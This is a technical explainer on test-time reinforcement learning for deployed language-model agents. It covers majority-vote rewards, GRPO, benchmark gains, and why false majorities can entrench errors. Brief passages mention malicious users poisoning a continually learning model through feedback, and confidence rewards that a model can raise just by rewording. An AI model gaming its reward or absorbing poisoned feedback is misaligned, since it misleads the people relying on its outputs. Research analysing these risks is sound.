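# Test-time reinforcement learning for deployed language-model agents: wrong consensus, policy collapse and when to update

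## What it means to update a deployed agent, and why one would do it

Test-time reinforcement learning continues to train a language model after its release, on the tasks that users bring or that a test contains, without anyone supplying the correct answers. Developers normally leave a released model unchanged until the next version. The reward usually comes from the model itself, which answers the same question many times and is trained to favour the answers that agree with one another. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) named the method and reported large gains on mathematics problems. But a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. This matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a database, because an agent that updates in this way starts each task with the weights left by the previous one.

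### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This makes the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the output $y$ after the input $x$. For an agent, $y$ can be an action, such as a database query, whose result becomes part of the next input. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. Because the tokens are drawn at random, two rollouts on the same task can differ.

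Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that rewarded outputs become more probable. Zuo and colleagues write the update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(y, y^*)\right]$$

$\eta$ is the step size, and $r$ is a reward that depends on how well the output $y$ matches a reference answer $y^*$. Ordinary training takes $y^*$ from an answer key, while TTRL uses the model's own majority answer and keeps the rest of the formula the same.

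To carry out the update, Zuo and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). So do Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, who train agents on sequences of related tasks. Earlier algorithms needed a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and uses the group's average instead. The advantage of rollout $i$, which sets the direction and size of its push on the weights, is

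$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If six of the eight succeed instead, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure has −1.73. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

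Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers, including Mirtaheri and colleagues, therefore leave it out, though the textbook warns that this also gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers. For test-time use, it matters more that an advantage compares a rollout only with the others in its group. The formula has no term for whether an answer is actually correct, so if the reward is wrong, GRPO pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction.

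### Measuring what an update does

Entropy measures the variety of a policy's outputs. For answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits. If training moves 97% of the probability to one of them and leaves 1% for each of the others, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A model that always gives the right answer has zero entropy, so low entropy can be harmless. But when entropy is low, new samples rarely include a different answer for a reward to strengthen.

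The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before training:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example just given, the divergence is about 1.76 bits. Standard GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the objective. In the gradient given in *DeepSeekMath*, this penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to each token's advantage. If training has doubled a token's probability, the added term is $-\beta/2$ and pulls the probability back down; if training has halved it, the term is $+\beta$ and pulls it back up. The penalty resists good changes as much as bad ones, and many implementations leave it out.

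*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the amount a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts tended to find solutions with a small divergence, so models trained this way forgot less than models trained on outside examples, which can move a model arbitrarily far from the reference policy. This favours reinforcement learning after release, but the finding concerns old skills and doesn't show whether the new behaviour is correct.

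Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. It uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, and trains only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 (the width of $B$) has about 262,000 trainable numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in $W$. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. This likeness will matter for safety because anyone who has kept the original model can remove the adapter, as they could the note. Mirtaheri and colleagues keep a single rank-32 adapter across a sequence of tasks, so each update builds on the ones before it.

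Researchers score the result in two ways. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. In their main experiments, Zuo and colleagues estimate it by drawing 16 answers to each question and taking the share that are correct. Maj@n is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among $n$ samples. The two scores can differ widely. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, pass@1 is 40%, but the most frequent answer among 64 samples is almost always correct. If a single wrong answer makes up the remaining 60%, pass@1 is still 40%, but the most frequent answer is usually wrong.

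### Four practices that go by the name of learning

"Continual learning" is a loose term for improvement after release that covers practices that change quite different things. The least invasive is a longer prompt, where a user or program adds instructions, examples or records of earlier attempts to the context, the text that the model processes before it answers. This changes the output, often a great deal, but not the weights. The effect ends with the session unless the text is saved.

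An agent can store what it learns in a written memory. After a task it writes notes to a file or database, and a later session loads the relevant ones into its context. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that repairs programs, revises a written "skill" based on the feedback, and retrieves it when a similar bug appears. Memory can also introduce errors. For example, a rule drawn from bugs at loop boundaries may be loaded into the prompt for a sorting problem, where it does not apply. But a person can read and delete such a note, which is not possible with a change spread over millions of weights.

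Periodic retraining changes the model's weights. The developer collects new data, trains a new version, runs whatever tests it chooses and releases it. This is slow and expensive, but someone can find out that the new version is worse before it is used.

Updating the weights during use removes that interval or shrinks it to almost nothing. The model trains on the tasks it is serving, and the changed model handles the next task. Test-time reinforcement learning is in this category, but sampling many answers and returning the most common one is not, even though TTRL starts with the same procedure. Hou and colleagues use persistence as the criterion, because search and voting can improve the answer to one query but usually leave the system unchanged afterwards.

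Updates also differ in how long they last. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, most test-time training methods work on one task or a fixed set of tasks and then reset the model. A bad update therefore harms only the results on those tasks. Newer systems keep the updated weights over an open-ended stream of tasks, so a bad update affects every later task.

### Reasons to change the weights

The most general reason to update a deployed agent is that the world changes from what it was in the training data. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates several kinds of change. An agent may meet a new domain. A fact may change on a particular day, as when someone revises a Wikipedia entry. Trends may shift slowly, as in companies' yearly financial filings. An agent's own actions also change its surroundings, and therefore the problem it faces at the next step. A learner following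 a slow trend should keep whatever stays true from year to year, but when a single fact changes, it has to replace that belief and leave the rest alone. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue more broadly, on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating.

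Rewards from the model itself are useful when there are no labels to train on. Zuo and colleagues argue that as tasks grow harder and more numerous, paying people to annotate them becomes impractical. Labels are even scarcer in deployment, since users mostly ask questions because they don't have the answer. Some tasks do provide outside feedback, such as a failed test or a database error, and an agent can learn more reliably from that than from its own judgment of its answers.

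In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues for updating models because the experience they gain in use is otherwise lost. By his account, 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the models. Yet use is where a model encounters a particular organisation's habits and the mistakes it tends to make there. Patel also argues that many skills can be learned only this way. A developer can run a thousand copies of a coding task in parallel, but nobody can replay an election or a court case. This seems a strong argument for getting experience into the weights somehow, but a weaker one for doing so during use, because a developer could gather the same experience and train on it for the next release.

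The last reason is that context has limited capacity. Hou and colleagues distinguish a hard limit, the maximum length of text a model can process, from a soft one, which arises because models use very long texts unevenly. Doubling the length of such a text therefore does not double what a model can draw from it. Summaries save room but lose information. Hou and colleagues call them brittle outside mainly text-based fields such as software engineering, because condensing the record can silently undo a hard-won optimisation by leaving out the reason for it. Longer contexts also take more computation, and *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that when a memory only adds notes, the context for each query grows in proportion to the number of past examples. The paper instead retrieves a bounded selection of notes, which keeps the length constant without changing the weights. Growth alone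 therefore does not make weight updates necessary, provided that retrieval finds the right notes.

### The reply that context and memory may suffice

Many people doubt that weight updates are needed at all. The fullest statement of this view is a 2026 forum post, *When Memories Get Good*, which proposes that an agent finish each task by writing short notes, which stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation, which it can look up on demand. In the post's example, a model has a context of one million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new notes per task, the other half lasts 50 days. The post assumes that by then the developer has released a better model, which takes over the notes, compresses them and carries on. The figures are invented but on the cautious side, since most notes could simply point to a document.

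Another reason the post gives to distrust the alternative is that a day's or even a month's work provides very little training data. A private set of weights may also need retraining whenever a new base model comes out, and providers would lose the savings they get from serving many users from the same weights.

Others reach a similar conclusion with shorter arguments. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that memory, LoRA adapters and occasional fine-tuning can provide much of what Patel finds lacking, such as adapting to a user's preferences, though not radical changes.

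Patel answers with an analogy in another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. A student tries to play the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. The notes may improve, but no student ever practises. The analogy works for skills that are hard to put into words, but it is weaker for an agent that already codes well and needs to know where a company keeps its files, which is the kind of case the forum post describes. *When Memories Get Good* concedes much of Patel's point, since it leaves gains in general ability to the next generation of models. In April 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still counted continuous learning among the unsolved problems, as Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

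A separate objection is that weight updates may be unwise even where they would help. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust current systems because their weights are static, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that learns continuously could behave differently for different users. *Transformer* adds that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model racism, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

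Those who favor memory over weight updates are probably right about most of the facts an agent needs in a particular job. It is still unclear whether they are right about skills, but an agent can use both methods, and Mirtaheri and colleagues got their best results by combining them. However, they trained the weights using graders that checked every attempt, which is different from having only the model's agreement with itself as a reward.

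### The argument against unchecked updates

The worry about such rewards can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A deployed model receives tasks without correct answers, so agreement among its own rollouts has to stand in for correctness.
2. On some tasks the model's most common answer is false (a wrong consensus), and drawing more samples does not reveal it.
3. Each update makes the answer that was already most common more probable.
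4. Therefore updates applied without a check can fix errors in place, or degrade the policy on other tasks as well.

Premise 1 does not apply to deployments that have tests or a reliable grader, because they do not need to use agreement as a proxy for correctness. Premise 2 is partly arithmetic, because more votes show more precisely which answer the model favours, and that answer may not be the true one. How often it is false depends on the model and the tasks, and can only be found by experiment. Premise 3 follows from the advantage formula when the majority answer earns the reward. Unless the group is unanimous, every rollout that gives the majority answer has a positive advantage and every other rollout has a negative one.

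The step to the conclusion is the easiest to dispute. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a false reward on one question competes with the rewards on hundreds of others. Errors might cancel, or learning from easy questions might correct the model on hard ones. The word "can" in the conclusion also leaves open how often updates do harm, and how badly. A gate, a rule that decides whether or how heavily to apply an update, takes computation and will sometimes reject a good update. It is worth using only if ungated updates do enough harm to outweigh these drawbacks.

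## Using the majority answer as the reward

TTRL differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in one short calculation, a majority vote that replaces the answer key. Later papers on test-time reinforcement learning routinely use it as the baseline.

### From 64 answers to an update

For each question, Zuo and colleagues run the following steps with the current weights:

1. Sample 64 rollouts.
2. Extract the final answer from each, usually a number that the model has placed in a box at the end.
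3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. It needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.
4. Keep 32 of the 64 rollouts for training. Give a reward of 1 to those whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Compute the advantages with GRPO and update the weights.

The extra votes make the pseudo-label more stable, and training on only half of the rollouts saves computation. The model samples with its new weights each time it returns to a question, so the pseudo-label can change. Zuo and colleagues make 10 passes over MATH-500 (500 competition problems), 30 over a set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 80 over AIME 2024 (30 harder competition questions). The model therefore generates 5,120 answers for every AIME question. Few users would wait for that many, so this version of the method suits a fixed batch of hard problems better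 than a live conversation.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts gives answer A five times, B twice and C once. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each A rollout has an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the others about −1.29. These numbers are the same whether or not A is true. If A is true, an answer key would have produced the same update. If B is true, an answer key would have given each B rollout +1.73 and every other rollout −0.58. In that case TTRL pushes A up and B down, the opposite of what the answer key would do, and moves only C in the right direction.

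### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Voting is one of two common ways to get a reward out of the model itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call rewards that compare several rollouts ensemble-based and rewards that measure the model's confidence within a single rollout certainty-based. One confidence reward is the negative of the average entropy:

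$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position $t$. A rollout that averages 0.24 bits per token gets a reward of −0.24 and one that averages 2 bits gets −2, so GRPO favours the first. Other versions of this reward use the probability of the whole rollout, or the distance between the model's distribution and a uniform one.

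Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but not essays. One variant relaxes this requirement by grouping answers with similar meanings. A confidence reward works on any text, but it depends on every token, not only the final answer. Two rollouts with the same answer can therefore earn different rewards, and a model can raise its reward just by changing its wording. The two rewards fail differently in long training runs, but both rely on the assumption that the outputs a model favours tend to be correct. He et al. also prove that repeated training on majority votes concentrates the policy on whichever answer was most common at the start, under assumptions examined in a later section.

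### The 2025 results

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to each benchmark separately, then measured pass@1 on the same benchmark. In their best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training for four of the six models in their main test. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

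| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of these changes are hard to interpret because the test sets are small. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out that a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and they found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Zuo and colleagues average 16 answers per question, which removes much of that noise. A gain of 27 points is equivalent to about eight more questions answered correctly, while Llama's gain of 5.4 points is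 equivalent to fewer than two. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's slight fall on GPQA is probably not important either, since the other five models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points there.

On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished with a pass@1 more than 20 points above its original maj@16. If training only taught a model to give its most frequent answer every time, pass@1 could not rise above the original maj@n. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite the figures for the 7B model on MATH-500, where maj@64 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. Training on other questions can cause this change through the shared weights, though votes on the question itself cannot.

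Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and the accuracy curve for that run stayed close to TTRL's. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for more models. The gap was also small for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, which reached 69.6% with votes and 70.9% with true labels. It was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40 AMC questions, where accuracy rose from 12.4% to 49.5% with votes and to 88.2% with true labels. Part of that 88.2% probably comes from memorizing the 40 answers, since the training supplied them. Even so, votes are not a near-perfect substitute for labels on every model and test.

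### Training and testing on the same questions

TTRL trains on the same questions that are later used to score it. The model never receives the answers, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense, and for a fixed batch of problems the score measures what the user wants to know. But the score does not show how well the updated model would do on new tasks, which matters more for an agent that keeps its updated weights. Training on the test questions also makes comparisons with models trained on separate data unfair, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge.

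There is some evidence that the gains carry over to problems the model did not train on. Zuo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmarks it had not trained on and found large improvements on all of them. In a study by He and colleagues, a different model trained on 40 AMC problems also improved on AIME 2024. However, it improved on both tests after training on 32 other problems too, and these were chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, so those gains did not come from correct labels.

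One possible explanation is the prompt format. Chat programs wrap each question in a template of fixed markers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained to expect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without the template, 21.6 points more than with it. Both scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised the score from 50.6% to 84.2%, also with greedy decoding, so leaving out the template would give nearly two-thirds of that gain without training. A single answer without the template is also more accurate than the untrained model's majority answer, which scored 66.4%, so the limit that TTRL passed was probably too low to begin with.

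The length of the answers also suggests a formatting problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, fewer than it solved at the middle level, and used 2,339 tokens on average. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71% of them and used 624 tokens on average. The untrained model may have been able to do the mathematics but unable to end its answers at the right point.

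Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and argue that many reported gains rest on starting scores that are too low. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true labels raised its MATH-500 score by 28.8 points, compared with 26.5 for majority votes and 21.4 for random rewards. Since random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from true labels, it is less impressive that majority votes came close to that gain.

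The gains may also come from memorization. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. It completed none from AIME 2025, which was released after the model. Training might therefore help the model retrieve answers it has already seen. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and still gained 15 points from TTRL. But the Qwen2.5 results on older tests are weak evidence that a model can learn new mathematics from its own answers.

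### Results on newer questions

In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by testing Qwen3 models on AIME 2026 and two university-run competitions, HMMT 2026 and BRUMO 2025, with extended reasoning switched on. The gains from TTRL are much smaller there, with average accuracy rising from 38.0% to 40.2% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 57.4% to 58.8% for the 4B model and from 60.7% to 63.0% for the 8B model. Their own method, TTPO, also penalises rollouts that disagree with the majority but trains the agreeing ones differently. It reached 45.2%, 61.1% and 65.3% on the same three models. All of the trained scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the weights) from each run, and choosing it requires the true answers, which a deployed system does not have.

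Larger gains still appear on older tests with short answers. In *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model rephrases each question and trains on the variants too. With answers capped at 3,072 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.9% to 46.7% with TTRL and to 50.0% with the rephrased questions. The cap and the age of the test don't fully explain the larger gains, since Zuo and colleagues gained about ten points with the same model when they let it reason at length. Wang and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, which may have limited their version of TTRL. A model that already reasons well seems more likely to gain a few points on new questions than to triple its score.

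### Why a wrong label can still give right rewards

TTRL works better than the accuracy of its labels would suggest. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true labels would have given. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong.

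In the example with eight rollouts, suppose the truth is D, which no rollout found. The five A rollouts wrongly earn 1, but B, B and C rightly earn 0, so the reward accuracy is 3/8 although the label is false. In general, if a false majority answer makes up a share $p_m$ of the rollouts and the true answer a share $p_*$, then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - p_m - p_*$$

because the only mistakes are to reward the majority answer and to withhold reward from the true one. Both shares were small on AIME. Across all questions, the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions. Combining 37% with 92% implies a reward accuracy of about 87% on the questions with false labels, where the majority answer and the true one together made up only 13% of rollouts. This also explains an odd observation by Zuo and colleagues, that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards.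 Its errors are more scattered, so fewer of them match the pseudo-label.

However, a reward accuracy of 92% is less reassuring than it looks. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. Reward accuracy also weights every rollout equally, but GRPO does not. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total upward push on the rewarded rollouts equals the total downward push on the others. If the pseudo-label is wrong, all of the upward push goes to a wrong answer, however few rollouts gave it.

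Wang and colleagues found the same imbalance on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B. The pseudo-label was wrong on about 85% of questions, and on those questions about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with it were also wrong. TTRL therefore rewarded a wrong answer on most questions, though most of the answers it penalized were also wrong.

### When wrong answers cluster

Lucky hits depend on wrong answers being scattered. If B is the true answer in the example, the formula gives a reward accuracy of 1/8, because the five rollouts that share a mistake are rewarded and the two correct ones are not. Shen and colleagues recorded a similar case during TTRL training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the AMC questions. Of 38,400 rollouts, 30,281 were rewarded, and 14,571 of those were wrong. Only 221 correct rollouts went unrewarded. Overall reward accuracy was 61%. It was also 61% late in the training of Qwen3-1.7B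 on AIME 2024, where giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been roughly 80% accurate. That model's pass@1 still rose from 14.0% to 20.2%, so reward accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether training will help.

Errors cluster when many rollouts make the same tempting mistake, or when a question has few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the leading answer always gets at least a quarter of the votes, so if that answer is wrong, reward accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Errors can scatter far more on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. TTRL can still help when there are few possible answers, as Bai and colleagues found when it raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA from 26.3% to 43.0%. Training can also create clusters by making the leading answer more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that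 the share of questions with a false majority rises sharply with difficulty.

Zuo and colleagues give two reasons TTRL can fail. One is unsuitable settings, such as the wrong batch size, the wrong sampling temperature (which controls how random the rollouts are), or too few passes over a small, hard dataset. The other is too little prior knowledge of the task. To test the effect of prior knowledge, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. The model still improved on the hardest level, but by only 17 points, compared with 45 on the easiest. They also warn that TTRL inherits the risk of collapse from other reinforcement learning, and that noisy labels and sparse, unfamiliar data increase that risk.

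Entropy stayed high throughout the failed AIME runs, which showed that the model was not settling on answers. A model that settles on wrong answers is harder to detect, because entropy falls and agreement rises just as they do in a successful run.

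## Wrong consensus: why more votes do not correct a false majority

A wrong consensus can exist before test-time training begins. With fixed weights, a model gives each possible answer to a question a fixed probability, which is the share of rollouts that would end in that answer if sampling continued forever. The consensus is wrong when the most probable answer is false.

A vote can also be wrong by chance, when the model's most likely answer is correct but a small sample happens to contain more copies of a wrong one. More votes make this error less likely, but when there is a wrong consensus, meaning that the model's most likely answer is false, they make that answer more certain to win.

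### Bias and variation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes for questions with two possible answers. Population-majority bias, $B$, is 1 if the model's most probable answer is false and 0 if it is true. Finite-rollout variation, $V$, is the probability that the majority among $m$ rollouts differs from the most probable answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

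$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

If the model favours the truth, $U = V$, and the vote is wrong only when the sample misses the favourite. If the model favours the false answer, $U = 1 - V$, and the vote is *right* only when the sample misses the favourite. Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the variation:

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that a single rollout is right. The chance that the vote misses the most likely answer shrinks exponentially as votes are added, and it shrinks faster the further $\rho$ is from one half in either direction.

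Suppose again that each rollout is right 40% of the time and that all the others share one wrong answer. The majority of 5 is then wrong about 68% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 95%. If each rollout is right 60% of the time, the same votes are wrong about 32% and 5% of the time. The bound is loose, since for 65 votes it guarantees only that $V$ is at most 27% when the true value is about 5%, but it does shrink as votes are added, as the true value does.

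A benchmark average can rise while more votes make wrong majorities more common on some of the questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of this type and is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30. Five votes per question produce a wrong majority on about 43 questions. With 65 votes the total falls to about 32, and no number of votes brings it below 30. Voting accuracy rises by 11 points, but among the 30 questions with a wrong consensus, wrong majorities increase from about 20 to more than 28.

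With three or more possible answers, the formula for $U$ is no longer exact, because a sample that doesn't give the most common wrong answer may give another wrong answer, but the conclusion still holds. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if the correct answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, the chance that $N$ votes select the correct answer is below $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$. Shen and colleagues give the example of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. If those shares are the model's real probabilities, the correct answer wins the vote less than 32% of the time with 32 rollouts, less than 10% with 64 and less than 1% with 128.

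The usual argument for voting comes from juries, where many people judge the same case and make different mistakes. Sixty-four rollouts are more like one person answering 64 times. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) describes the rollouts on a question as falling into a few "reasoning basins", each made up of one final answer and the solutions that reach it, and calls the rollouts dependent for this reason. Strictly, each rollout is an independent draw once the weights and the prompt are fixed, but all the draws come from the same distribution, so they repeat its errors.

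### Why the model's own samples cannot reveal a false majority

If a model answers A to a question 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, its samples would look the same whether A or B were true, because their probabilities depend only on the weights and the prompt. A rule that uses only the samples must therefore give the same result in both cases, and that result is wrong in one of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that population-majority bias is generally unidentifiable without outside supervision, and their remedy, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only the effects of variation. Agreement does show how stable a vote is. If 29 of 32 rollouts agree, another 32 will almost certainly have the same winner.

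Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is correct. Someone with a set of labelled questions might find that answers with 90% agreement are right 95% of the time. But measuring that rate requires the labels, and the rate does not identify which answers are wrong. Besides its final answer, a rollout includes reasoning that someone could check, and the model's internal activations may carry traces of an error.

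Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how far such traces help with "self-consistent errors", where the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They scored each detection method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow partly from the definition, since self-consistent errors leave the method no disagreement to measure. Small classifiers that read the model's activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same dataset. Those classifiers needed labelled answers for training, which a deployed model has only if someone collected them beforehand.

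### How often the majority is wrong

The table gives the share of questions on which the majority of 16 rollouts was wrong. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B come from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The others come from *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), which tested three newer reasoning models on the same 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

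| Model | Questions | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AMC | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 150 contest questions | 30.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 150 contest questions | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 150 contest questions | 15.8% |

Wrong majorities become much more common as difficulty increases (first three rows) and less common with better models (last three rows). The figures reflect both bias and random variation, because 16 votes are few enough for luck to affect which answer wins.

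Ma and Zhang drew eight fresh rollouts per question from the same model. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and at least five agreed on a different answer in only 4.5%. In most of the remaining cases, the fresh rollouts were split. Wrong votes therefore typically came from questions on which the model had no strong favourite, but in a sizeable minority of cases it clearly favoured a wrong answer.

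All eight fresh rollouts matched the voted answer in 48% of all cases, but in only 8.2% of the cases where the vote was wrong. Since 21.6% of all votes were wrong, a unanimously confirmed vote was wrong about 4% of the time. For these models, on these questions, strong agreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is right. However, an updating rule that accepted only unanimously confirmed votes would still train on some wrong answers, and more sampling would be very unlikely to expose them.

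Better models may not eliminate the errors that voting misses. Tan and colleagues counted errors on science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but voting could detect a smaller share of them. The study tested 2024 models on short factual questions, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models that reason at length.

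### Where false majorities come from

Some false majorities are misconceptions, probably learned from the training data. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of local cultural knowledge, found that the most common error was confusing one custom, dish or symbol with another. Often a model got the broad region or topic right but gave a substitute that is better known worldwide. Different models can also share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

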